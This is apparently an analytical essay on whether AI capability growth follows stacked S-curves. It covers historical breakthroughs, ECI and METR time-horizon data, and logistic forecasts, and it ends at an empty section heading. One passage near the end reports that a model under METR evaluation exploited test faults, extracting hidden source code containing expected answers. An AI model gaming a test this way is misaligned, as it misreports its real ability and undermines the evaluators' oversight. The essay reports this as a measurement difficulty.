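Developers have also changed what they train on. According to Lambert, the field moved within months from mathematics and code puzzles to agents that use tools over many steps. DeepSeek combined reasoning with tool use in V3.2 in December 2025, and in the first four months of 2026 the Chinese companies behind the GLM and Kimi models released versions for longer autonomous work. New kinds of tasks add to the supply of problems, which was one of the limits Epoch AI had worried about. They may also start new S-curves, but the published experiments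 mostly use single mathematics questions and can't show how high those curves go.

Ord's arithmetic about cost still holds. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase in spending on it raises the total training cost more than fivefold, regardless of the slope of the curve. Developers can delay that point with better algorithms, or they can pay the higher cost as long as each new model earns enough to cover it.

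## How the period has been divided, and whether the curves are separate

In 2025 several researchers divided the recent history of AI into periods, and no two chose the same boundaries. They disagree about whether a new period begins with a change in the data, the training method, or what researchers spend their time and money on. Others think little changed except the amount of compute.

### Four breakthroughs, four data sources

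In Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI*, the researcher Jack Morris counts four breakthroughs: deep neural networks, transformers, RLHF and reasoning. He argues that the methods behind them are decades old. The usual way of pretraining language models goes back to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s, and the reinforcement learning behind RLHF and reasoning models goes back to policy-gradient methods from 1992.

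He thinks the data was the new element each time. AlexNet used ImageNet, transformers used text from the web, RLHF used human ratings, and reasoning models used "verifiers", programs such as calculators and compilers that can check an answer. In his view, if nobody had invented AlexNet or the transformer, some other network would probably have learned from the same data.

Morris counts four breakthroughs instead of five because he treats the transformer and the scaling of pretraining as one. But the translation transformer of 2017 brought no new data, and researchers had pretrained LSTMs on plain text before the first GPT appeared. Pretraining brought the new data source, and the transformer made very large amounts of that data worth using.

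ImageNet fits Morris's account only partly. Contestants in 2010 and 2011 already had its photographs, and between 2012 and 2017 the winning error fell sevenfold on roughly the same training set. That drop is hard to reconcile with his stronger claim that a dataset limits how much a model can learn from it, whatever the method. His evidence is a project in which researchers spent about a year adjusting a state-space model until it matched a transformer trained on the same data. The two designs may have reached a limit set by the data, or the researchers may have stopped once they caught up.

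His argument is better supported for recent language models. In small-scale experiments with recipes from 2019 to 2025, better data saved about three times as much compute as better model design.

Verifiers such as compilers are an unusual data source because the model produces the examples itself by attempting problems, and the verifier only checks them. A developer with more chips can therefore generate more of this data, at least until suitable problems run out, so the difference between new data and more compute becomes fairly small.

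### Simulation, human data and experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, also divide the period by where the data come from, but into fewer eras. In the era of simulation, reinforcement learning systems mastered games such as Go, which they could practise in a simulator with a clear score. In the era of human data that followed, language models were trained on text and ratings from people. Silver and Sutton expect an era of experience next, in which systems learn mainly from the results of their own actions.

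"Welcome to the Era of Experience", by David Silver and Richard Sutton, describes a change from AI that learns mainly from human data to AI that learns mainly from its own experience. Its example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves mathematical theorems. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written over many years, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

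Photograph labels, translated sentences, web text and contractors' rankings all come from people, so by Silver and Sutton's criterion only reasoning models differ in kind from the other four methods. Silver and Sutton's timeline plots the share of the field's effort and compute that goes into reinforcement learning, not capability. That share rises, falls and rises again, but a method can lose share while it is still improving.

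Silver and Sutton wrote that progress from human data alone was "demonstrably slowing". OpenAI's pretraining loss fell quickly in 2026, which makes that claim harder to defend, although outsiders do not know how much of the training text was human-written.

### Ages of research and scaling

Ilya Sutskever divides the period by what researchers were doing. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, with "error bars" on the dates. In the age of research, people tried many ideas. Then GPT-3 and the scaling laws gave companies a recipe with a predictable return, which he calls a low-risk way to invest, and everyone adopted it. He thinks another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but not transform everything, so the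 field has to look for ideas again.

He supports this by noting that earlier ideas were developed with little compute. AlexNet was trained on two graphics processors, and no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64. Patel objected that the transformer became the standard only after people had validated it at larger and larger scale, and asked how a laboratory with 50 ideas and less compute would recognise the next one. Sutskever replied that his own company, Safe Superintelligence, has enough compute to convince itself and others. It has raised $3 billion to do research instead of selling products, so he has a stake in the answer.

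The five methods do not fit Sutskever's dates well. Instruction tuning reached the public in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024, both during the age of scaling. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, so research had not stopped. Compute also kept growing in the age of research, as Patel pointed out. And 2025 now looks early for the end of scaling, given that OpenAI's pretraining loss improved a few months later. Sutskever could answer that OpenAI credits long-term research as well as compute for that improvement.

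His ages are better read as describing what limited progress in each period. In the 1990s, he says, people had good ideas but lacked the computers to demonstrate them, and by 2025 there were more companies than ideas.

### Stages in making one model

Karpathy (2025), in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, lists the steps developers follow to build a language model. By his account, there were three at the start of 2025: pretraining (from about 2020), then supervised fine-tuning and RLHF (both from about 2022). During 2025, reinforcement learning on checkable rewards became the fourth.

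Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, considers fine-tuning and RLHF short stages that take little computation. The newer reinforcement-learning stage allows much longer training. It gave so much capability per dollar that it "gobbled up the compute that was originally intended for pretraining", so models in 2025 were similar in size but had longer reinforcement-learning runs.

Raschka (2025), in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, makes a finer list, with one main focus per year:

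- 2022: RLHF
- 2023: fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network
- 2024: mid-training, an extra stage between pretraining and fine-tuning
- 2025: reinforcement learning on checkable rewards

A list of what people worked on will have an entry for every year, whether or not a new curve began. LoRA reduces the resources needed for fine-tuning but gives developers nothing new to scale, so it fails the test for a separate curve. Reinforcement learning on checkable rewards does count as one, because developers can increase both the training and, as Karpathy notes, the length of the reasoning the model generates for each answer.

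### One curve, made of compute

Another possibility is that there was never a series of separate curves. Compute grew throughout, and each method was the best way to use it at the time. People who hold this view usually cite *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), which looks back over 70 years of AI research. Sutton argues that researchers tend to design systems as if the available compute were fixed, so they build in their own knowledge of the problem. This helps at first, but then progress plateaus. Meanwhile compute becomes much cheaper, and general methods that can use any amount of it outperform the specialized ones.

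A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997 through massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

Richard Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. Much of the evidence on the five methods supports this. Graphics processors made AlexNet practical, and the transformer's estimated advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. Reasoning models use both search and learning, since they are trained with reinforcement learning and sampling many answers is a simple form of search. On this view, a flat stretch for one method matters little, because the compute goes to another. The encyclopaedia article *Bitter lesson* cites a review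 that found strong adherence to Sutton's principles in 20 years of papers from CVPR, a major computer-vision conference.

But more compute sometimes helped only after the method changed. Deeper image networks, for example, needed skip connections before they could benefit from the extra computation. Instruction tuning fits an explanation based on compute even less well, because it took little compute and its gains in user preference came mostly from people's examples and rankings.

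The methods also drove the growth in compute, at least as much as compute drove the methods. OpenAI's largest pretraining runs grew roughly 100,000-fold between 2018 and 2023. If chips doubled in performance per dollar every 18 months, they became about 10 times better over that period. Most of the remaining factor of 10,000 must have come from bigger budgets, which companies approved because they had seen from pretraining that the spending would bring results. Pretraining comes closest to a single curve of compute, but even there a better balance of text and parameters made a large difference.

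### Layers and replacements

Jet engines replaced propellers on long-distance airliners, and a jet can fly without a propeller. A stack of S-curves in this sense requires each method to make the previous one unnecessary. The table shows how far this was true of the five methods.

| Method | New data source | New architecture | New training objective | Is what it built on or competed with still in use? |
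| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional networks | No, the 2010 and 2011 winners also used ImageNet | Yes, compared with earlier winners | No, still classifying photographs | Hand-designed features have largely gone |
| Attention-based sequence models | No, the same translated sentences | Yes | No, still predicting the translation | Recurrent networks have mostly gone, though state-space layers resemble them |
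| Scaling of pretraining | Yes, plain text from the web | No, the transformer | Partly, predicting any text instead of a translation | Yes, the transformer |
| Instruction tuning and RLHF | Yes, people's examples and rankings | No | Yes, replies that people prefer | Yes, pretraining |
| Test-time compute and reasoning | Yes, problems with checkable answers | No | Yes, correct final answers | Yes, pretraining and usually instruction tuning |

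Convolutional networks replaced older methods for images and attention did the same for language, but neither replaced the other. Vision and language had separate histories until transformers spread to images after 2020, so a chart that shows attention following convolutional networks joins two separate series.

From 2018 on, each new method was added to the ones before it. Without pretraining, a reasoning model would lose almost all its ability. Human feedback is less essential, since DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason without it. The order in which the methods were added is therefore partly a historical accident.

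Layering affects how to interpret a flat stretch in a curve. A larger base model raises the performance that reinforcement learning can reach, whereas better jets did not improve propellers. An improvement in an old layer can therefore look like progress in a new one.

The methods draw on the same budget. In Karpathy's account of 2025, reinforcement learning took compute from pretraining, so it may have caused part of pretraining's plateau rather than followed it.

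### Candidates for the next curve

The evidence is strongest for long-running agents, which work with tools over many steps. In April 2025 Morris thought anyone who believed an agent could run for an hour without help was fooling themselves. Simon Willison, a programmer who follows language models closely, said at a conference in May 2026 that coding agents had crossed a threshold the previous November and could now do real work. He attributed this to the reinforcement learning that OpenAI and Anthropic had done for most of 2025 (*The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, 2026). This is one experienced user's judgement, but he sells neither company's models. It is also more informative than benchmark scores, which Karpathy stopped trusting in 2025 because any task a program can score can also be used for training.

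Agents need a new input, environments where a model can act and a program can check the result. Sutskever had heard that every company has teams producing these environments. But agents are trained with the same method as reasoning models, so they look more like an extension of that curve than a separate one.

Reinforcement learning on long tasks may need a better method. In its simplest form, the model gets a score only at the end, perhaps after hundreds of thousands of actions, and learns nothing before then. Sutskever expects developers to use a value function, which estimates partway through how well things are going, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. He concedes that anything possible with a value function is possible without one, only more slowly. By that description, a value function would make better use of an existing input rather than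 start a new curve.

Continual learning would be a clearer break. At present a developer trains a model, freezes its parameters and releases it, so the model learns nothing permanent from the people who use it. Sutskever imagines releasing something like a very bright 15-year-old, who knows little but can learn any job. Training would then continue after release, with experience from use as a new input.

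The results so far are small. Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?*, an October 2026 opinion piece, describes work published at MIT in June 2025, in which language models wrote their own training notes and used them to update their parameters. A model with a billion parameters went from solving none of the puzzles in a test set to solving over 70%. The writer expects companies to release such models soon and guesses that only safety concerns are holding them back. Another explanation is catastrophic forgetting, where a network loses old knowledge as it learns something new. Sutton calls it "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, but he has just founded Oak Lab, a company to build agents that learn continuously.

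Investors are interested too. David Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, and *Learning from experience* (2026) puts the company's first funding round at about $1 billion. The funding reflects investors' expectations and isn't evidence that the method works.

Morris's own candidates are video and robots. He cites a figure of 500 hours of video uploaded to YouTube every minute, or about 82 years of footage a day. Video also carries information about physics and tone of voice that text leaves out. It would fit his theory as a larger and richer source of pretraining data. But he said that using it would require more efficient models or bigger computers, and video does not yet seem to have produced a general jump in ability like those from GPT-3 and o1.

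Robot data is further from being usable. Morris wrote that developers could not yet gather and process sensor data in a form suitable for training large models. Sutskever thinks robots can become dexterous after a huge amount of practice in simulation, but he says learning a new skill quickly in the real world, as a person does, "seems very out of reach".

The field may also need nothing new soon. In November 2026, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, argued that the remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" and no longer intelligence (Raj, 2026, *Superintelligence is arriving*). He was reacting to a claim that a mathematician at Anthropic had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture, with Claude's help. Mathematicians were still checking the proof, and Wang runs a laboratory that sells the same kind of system. If he is right, progress over the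 next few years will come from the layers that already exist, with a good deal of engineering to connect them to particular jobs.

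## How long the gaps lasted

The take-off dates of the five methods give only four intervals, and the lengths of those intervals depend on which system marks each take-off. People who say that breakthroughs are coming faster usually rely on a list of dates like this one. If the intervals are getting shorter, the next method may be close.

### The spacing between take-offs

AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in September 2012, the transformer paper appeared in June 2017, and OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. The scaling of pretraining could plausibly be dated to the first GPT (June 2018) or GPT-3 (May 2020), and instruction tuning to InstructGPT (January 2022) or ChatGPT (November 2022), so there are four possible sets of intervals.

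| Interval, in months | GPT-3 and InstructGPT | GPT and ChatGPT | GPT-3 and ChatGPT | GPT and InstructGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet to the transformer | 57 | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| Transformer to pretraining | 35 | 12 | 35 | 12 |
| Pretraining to instruction tuning | 20 | 53 | 30 | 43 |
| Instruction tuning to o1-preview | 32 | 22 | 22 | 32 |

Of the four columns, only the one that uses both GPT-3 and ChatGPT, probably the most famous systems, has intervals that shrink every time. Each column adds up to 144 months, so the average interval is always three years.

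The later intervals are shorter than the earlier ones if GPT-3 is used as the milestone between them, but not if GPT is. With GPT-3, the first two intervals average 46 months and the last two average 26. With GPT, the averages are 34.5 and 37.5 months.

If a take-off begins when rapid gains start, the earlier date is the better one for both methods. GPT was already setting records in 2018, and OpenAI had used ChatGPT's method for InstructGPT before ChatGPT brought it to public attention. The last column therefore fits the definition best, and its intervals do not get steadily shorter.

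Even the column of shrinking intervals would be weak evidence of a trend. Its first interval runs from image recognition to translation, and the two developed separately. Without that interval, only three remain, and three intervals in random order would run from longest to shortest one time in six.

The length of the latest interval, which began with o1-preview, depends on whether long-running coding agents count as a new method. If they do, and Simon Willison is right that they crossed a threshold in November 2025, it lasted only 14 months. If they are an extension of reasoning models, it had reached 26 months by November 2026, already longer than some earlier intervals, and had not ended.

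### Why the early gaps have no clear length

Measuring the gap between two methods requires a benchmark on which both were tested. Progress on ImageNet slowed after 2015, and vision transformers arrived in 2020, which would make the gap five years if they count as a new curve. The first transformer appeared in 2017, but that doesn't make the gap two years, because it translated sentences and did not improve image recognition.

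The next gap looks like zero, because GPT came out in mid-2018, as progress in translation systems trained on human-translated sentence pairs was flattening. Two years later, though, GPT-3 was still far behind specialised systems at English-to-German translation. The gap after that was negative, because instruction tuning took off more than a year before GPT-4, while pretraining was still bringing large gains. The gains from instruction tuning appeared mainly in user preferences.

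Comparing language models across eras is also hard because older tests become too easy for newer models. Epoch AI found that most benchmarks on which GPT-3 had a meaningful score were saturated before GPT-5 came out. For example, OpenAI's o3 got 93% on the broad exam MMLU, and o4-mini got 99% on the coding test HumanEval.

METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time, is available for all three models. It grew 36-fold in the 34 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, so it doubled about every 6.6 months in the first period and every 6.2 months in the second. The rates are nearly equal, but three points cannot show whether progress stalled between models.

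### From GPT-4 to the first reasoning models

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers the period from GPT-4 to the first reasoning models in more detail. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model by fitting a logistic curve for each benchmark that relates a model's general ability to its expected result. The index has no maximum, and its hard tests still separate strong models after the easy ones stop doing so. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the scores are useful only for comparing models or rates of progress.

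The table shows selected record-holders from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026.

| Model | Release | ECI | Points per year since the row above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | 1.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 12 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 29 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 11 |
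| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 18 |

The record rose by 3.8 points in the 15 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or 3.0 points a year. It then rose by 20 points in under 14 months, or 17.7 points a year, about six times as fast. The size of the second rise is set by definition, because both ends are fixed points of the scale, but the ratio between the two rates is informative.

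That ratio depends heavily on GPT-4's score, which has a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. Epoch AI scores the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at 121.9, so two versions released three months apart differ by more than the gain from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If GPT-4's true score is about 122, the rate in the first stretch would be 6.4 points a year, and the second stretch would be only about three times as fast.

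METR's time horizon shows a milder slowdown. In the METR results that Epoch AI lists, the horizon was 5.4 minutes for GPT-4, 18.7 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 137 minutes for GPT-5. It doubled about every 8.5 months between the first two models and about every 4.7 months between the last two. The margins of error are wide (2.5 to 9.7 minutes for GPT-4).

Epoch AI dated the change by fitting two connected straight lines to the record scores from December 2021 to December 2025. In the best fit, the slope rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year on 8 April 2024, and the 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. The first slope is well above 3 points a year because Epoch AI included older models in this analysis. Between Google's GLaM in December 2021 and GPT-4, the record rose from 109.0 to 125.8, about 13 points a year.

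If those older scores are right, progress was fast, then slow, then fast again, which is what a gap between two S-curves would look like. A fit with a single bend can't show this, because its first line averages the fast and slow periods. But the early scores are very uncertain. GLaM's interval, for example, runs from 89 to 116.

The bend in April 2024 comes five months before o1-preview. The method could explain part of the difference, since the two lines have to meet and a sudden jump in September would move the corner earlier. But models without long reasoning had also begun to improve faster. From GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the best of them gained 10 points, or about 11 a year, after gaining only 1.4 points in the previous 13 months.

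So the slow stretch ended before reasoning models arrived, at least on this index. But the division between reasoning and non-reasoning models is not entirely clear-cut. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) points out that developers began using more reinforcement learning in post-training in the same few months, and some of that could have helped models that Epoch AI counts as non-reasoning.

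### Possible causes of the slow stretch

GPT-4 may have been unusually far ahead. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that it held the highest score for 352 days. The next-longest lead was o1's, at 98 days, and the median lead since GPT-4 is about seven weeks.

Epoch AI counts any higher score as a change of leader. Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 in February 2024 by about 0.3 points, far less than the margin of error. o1-mini, released 18 months after GPT-4, was the first record-setting model whose 90% interval was entirely above GPT-4's.

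The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* suggests that GPT-4 led for so long either because it was exceptional and rivals needed a year to match it, or because competition has become much fiercer since. Both could be true, and Epoch AI's scores support the first. When GPT-4 came out, the best model from another company was Google's PaLM, which scored 114.6, about 11 points lower. By June 2024 Anthropic had reached 130, so the best score outside OpenAI rose by about 12 points a year, while the overall record rose by 3 points a year.

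That is close to the pace of the reasoning era, so the methods of 2023 still produced large gains for companies that had not yet used them fully. The leader may not have been able to move as fast. Catching up is probably easier than leading, because rivals knew that a model as good as GPT-4 was possible.

OpenAI's own models barely improved. GPT-4o's November 2024 version scored 129.4, 3.2 points more than GPT-4 had scored 20 months earlier. One explanation is that OpenAI was working on cheaper models, which don't need to set records. GPT-4o mini, a small model from July 2024, scored 126.9, slightly above GPT-4. Making last year's ability much cheaper is real progress, but a chart of the best scores doesn't show it.

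The estimates of training compute fit this explanation. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 2.7 × 10^25, an increase of about 30% in 15 months. At the long-run pace of fivefold a year, compute would have grown almost eightfold. The figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is rough, because it comes from a remark by Anthropic's chief executive that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Epoch AI inferred its estimates for GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus from benchmark scores, so they can't be used as evidence here.

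The remaining explanation is that pretraining had flattened. Reports that scaling had stalled appeared in November 2024, several months after the index began to rise faster. GPT-4.5, with about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, then scored 137.6, 11.4 points more than GPT-4 and 8.2 more than the latest GPT-4o. Like the comparison with the Llama models, this is evidence that returns had not collapsed, although not all of the gain came from compute.

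Progress after GPT-4 most likely looked slow because GPT-4's lead hid other companies' progress for the first year, and because no company released a much larger model until GPT-4.5. It is harder to say whether companies chose to build smaller models or tried to build larger ones and failed. Either way, larger training runs would probably have raised the record sooner, so the slow stretch is poor evidence that pretraining had reached its ceiling.

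### Slow stretches since 2024

No gap since then has been as long. The closest began in April 2025, when o3 set the record at 147.1. By mid-November, just before Gemini 3 Pro came out, the record had risen 3.2 points to 150.3. That seven-month gain, which includes the release of GPT-5, is about 5.5 points a year. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro then raised the record by almost 5 points in under a month.

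A shorter pause followed in 2026. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on 9 June. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 came within 1.5 points of it in July, but the record still stood on 1 September, 84 days after it was set. By then it was 2.7 points below Epoch AI's straight-line trend of 14 points a year, or about ten weeks behind.

The gap had closed by November 2026. Globaia's *The Acceleration*, a page of charts that uses Epoch AI's index, gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 for that month. Epoch AI's trend, extended to mid-November, gives 168, with a 90% range of about 164 to 174. The comparison is approximate because Globaia's scores may come from a later version of the index. Its score for GPT-4, 122, matches Epoch AI's score for the June 2023 version of the model and may refer to that version.

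Globaia also cites METR's finding that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards. With other companies' models included, the speed-up falls from 1.9-fold to 1.4-fold. METR says this may be because Anthropic trailed the leaders in 2025 and then caught up, or because other companies tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks.

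Long flat stretches are less likely when companies release more often, because publishing each small improvement produces a smoother record than waiting for a large one. A lead as long as GPT-4's 352 days would now be about seven times the typical length, so it would be much easier to notice than GPT-4's was in 2023.

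## Whether the combined data show stacked S-curves

No benchmark covers all five methods, so a test on combined data has to leave out image recognition and translation and start with language models. Two measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon, span enough of those models to be useful. Growth on both sped up in 2024, and neither has visibly levelled off since. One group of researchers nevertheless finds S-curves in the time horizons, and several others doubt that anyone can tell from data like these whether growth follows S-curves.

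### What the time horizon measures

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, contractors with about five years' experience attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Each AI model then tries every task six times, and a program scores the results. METR fits the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t to

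p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the time horizon and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 60 minutes and β = 1, the model solves 80% of 15-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length. It describes one model at one moment, so it has nothing to do with whether progress over time follows an S-curve.

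The horizon measures difficulty, and a model usually finishes a task much faster than the person did. GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes its horizon. It always fails on another third and has mixed results on the rest.

The record horizons lie close to a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale against release date, so their growth has been roughly exponential. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that, on METR's current set of tasks, the record doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025 (95% interval 162 to 223) and every 131 days since 2023 (107 to 161). The two intervals do not quite overlap, so growth probably sped up.

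### A forecast built from S-curves

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) argues that METR's time-horizon data support a plateau about as well as they support exponential growth. The researchers first fitted a single logistic curve to the horizons of the 15 record-setting models from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025). The curve's midpoint fell on 6 June 2025, so on this reading growth had already begun to slow.

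They also tried a formula with separate parts for the underlying model and for reasoning:

h = γ₁ × base(d) × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning(d))

Here d is the release date, γ₁ and γ₂ are constants, and the reasoning part is zero for models that do not use reasoning. In the main version, base and reasoning are both logistic curves. The researchers multiply the parts because they think reasoning is useless without a strong base model and makes a strong one much better. The base curve has its midpoint on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning curve on 6 June 2026.

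| Curve | Mean squared error | Square root, in minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single logistic curve | 27.37 | 5.2 |
| Two parts, logistic | 203.69 | 14.3 |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18.4 |
| Two parts, flexible spline | 511.80 | 22.6 |
| Two parts, exponential | 2,874.67 | 53.6 |

The last column assumes horizons in minutes, as in METR's data. It is weak evidence for S-curves, even though its numbers clearly favor them, because the curves were fitted to different quantities. The two-part exponential in the last row becomes METR's exponential when γ₂ is zero, so its best fit must be at least as good as METR's. Its error is more than eight times as large because the researchers fitted the two-part curves to the models' successes and failures on individual tasks, while METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon. Only the single logistic curve was fitted by directly minimizing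 the error shown in the table.

Squared error in minutes also gives old models almost no weight. A 10% error on GPT-5's horizon adds about 188 to the sum of squared errors, while predicting zero for GPT-4, whose horizon is 5.4 minutes, adds only 29. The single curve therefore mostly describes the few models released in 2025.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They say that the comparison is unfair because the fitting methods differ, that they measured every error on the same data they fitted, and that their formulas have more adjustable constants than METR's line. They add that nobody has validated the multiplication and that two parts leave out much of what improved models. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and wanted to show how fragile forecasts of it are. *Position*, the version for the machine-learning conference ICML, states more bluntly in its title that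 AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially, but its abstract keeps the same modest aim.

The reasoning curve's midpoint also comes more than six months after the last model in the data. At most seven of the 15 models use reasoning, and a logistic curve's ceiling is hard to estimate from data that end before its midpoint.

### What happens when S-curves multiply

The paper also contains a theorem about the product of k logistic S-curves with equal steepness and midpoints spaced α apart. The theorem holds regardless of how good the fit is. The product grows exponentially well before the first midpoint, grows more and more slowly between the first and last midpoints, and flattens after the last.

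The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. A logistic curve with a steepness of 1 per year has a growth rate close to 1 long before its midpoint, 0.5 at the midpoint and almost 0 long after it. The table shows three such curves, with midpoints at years 4, 8 and 12, and their product, each as a percentage of its own ceiling.

| Year | Curve A | Curve B | Curve C | Product | Growth rate per year | Doubling time (months) |
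| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 11.9 | 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.000001 | 2.88 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 50.0 | 1.8 | 0.03 | 0.0003 | 2.48 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 88.1 | 11.9 | 0.25 | 0.026 | 2.00 | 4.2 |
| 8 | 98.2 | 50.0 | 1.8 | 0.88 | 1.50 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 99.8 | 88.1 | 11.9 | 10.5 | 1.00 | 8.3 |
| 12 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 50.0 | 49.1 | 0.52 | 16 |
| 14 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 88.1 | 87.9 | 0.12 | 68 |

The growth rate drops by about 1 each time a curve passes its midpoint, so the product of the curves bends downwards throughout on a logarithmic chart. It would be straight only if a new curve were added each time an old one passed its midpoint. Ge and colleagues conclude that exponential progress depends on continued breakthroughs.

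METR's doubling times have become shorter, which a fixed set of multiplied curves cannot produce. A new curve must have joined the set, and reasoning training is the obvious candidate. The theorem fits this history poorly because it assumes that every curve grows from the start, which would mean reasoning training was already improving exponentially in 2019. The fitted formula avoids this problem by including the reasoning part only for reasoning models.

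### The forecast against later measurements

The single logistic curve soon failed. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the midpoint, and this curve passed its midpoint two months before GPT-5's release. Because it fits the 15 models closely, its ceiling can't be much above five hours.

| Model | Added to METR's page | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
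| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 53 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The preprint's 15 models do not include Claude Opus 4.5, although METR published a figure for it seven weeks before the preprint's date. Opus 4.6 followed 11 days after the preprint. Estimates as high as 12 hours are very uncertain, but even half that would be above the ceiling.

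The two-part formula did somewhat better at first, but only in that it stayed close to METR's original trend, a doubling every seven months, until about July 2026. Starting from GPT-5's horizon, that trend would have reached roughly seven hours by then, but Opus 4.6 had already passed that level in February, so METR's exponential was also too low. After June 2026 the two-part formula allows at most another fourfold rise, because both of its logistic curves are at or past their midpoints and each can at most double again. Its base curve is also hard to reconcile with the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026.

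METR's tasks can't test the predicted plateau, however, because it was forecast at almost exactly the point where their measurements become unreliable. METR warns that this happens above 16 hours, and Mythos Preview was the first model in that range. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR thinks the tasks could still tell a much more capable model from the public models of the time, but does not consider the numbers robust enough for precise comparisons or extrapolation. If horizons stopped rising on this chart, the first explanation to check would be the limits of the tests.

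Cheating also makes progress harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR counted attempts in which the model exploited faults in the test, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. By September, METR (2026) was assessing Claude Opus 5.5 on just five difficult tasks.

The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic also suggests that progress has not plateaued, at least for now. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR ruled out faster growth in compute as the cause and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty. METR saw no major obstacle over the next 12 months but said it had little confidence in that conclusion. Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders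 cannot check much of this.

### How long a trend should last

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander ranked the forecast first in a mock hall of fame for premature S-curves, ahead of official projections that solar power's growth would soon slow. He accepts that all exponential growth ends, but points out that it need not end at the time someone is analysing it.

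For anyone who does not understand what drives a trend, he recommends Lindy's law, by which a process will typically last about as long again as it has lasted already. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, which gives another seven years. If durations follow a Pareto distribution of the simplest kind, the chance that a trend of age A ends within the next s years is

s / (A + s)

With A = 7 and s = 2, this is 2/9, or 22%, the figure Alexander gives.

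The estimate depends heavily on A, the age of the trend. METR's time horizons have grown faster since about the time of the first reasoning models. If the present trend began with o1-preview, A was 20 months in May 2026, and the chance of the trend ending within two years was 24/44, or 55%. Alexander concedes that the starting date is somewhat arbitrary and that he doesn't know what a Pareto distribution would mean for AI.

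His own example of airspeed records shows another weakness. Each of three or four generations of aircraft engine improved until it reached a limit, and together they formed a stack of S-curves. The record then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody wanted to pay for the next generation. In the year of the last record, Lindy's law would have predicted that the trend would continue for a long time.

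Alexander offers the rule as a default for people who treat AI as a black box, and he reasonably asks those who expect a plateau to explain what will cause it. But much is known about training budgets, chip supply and the cost of scaling each stage, so an estimate that uses this information should carry more weight than the rule.

### Eight curves on four measures

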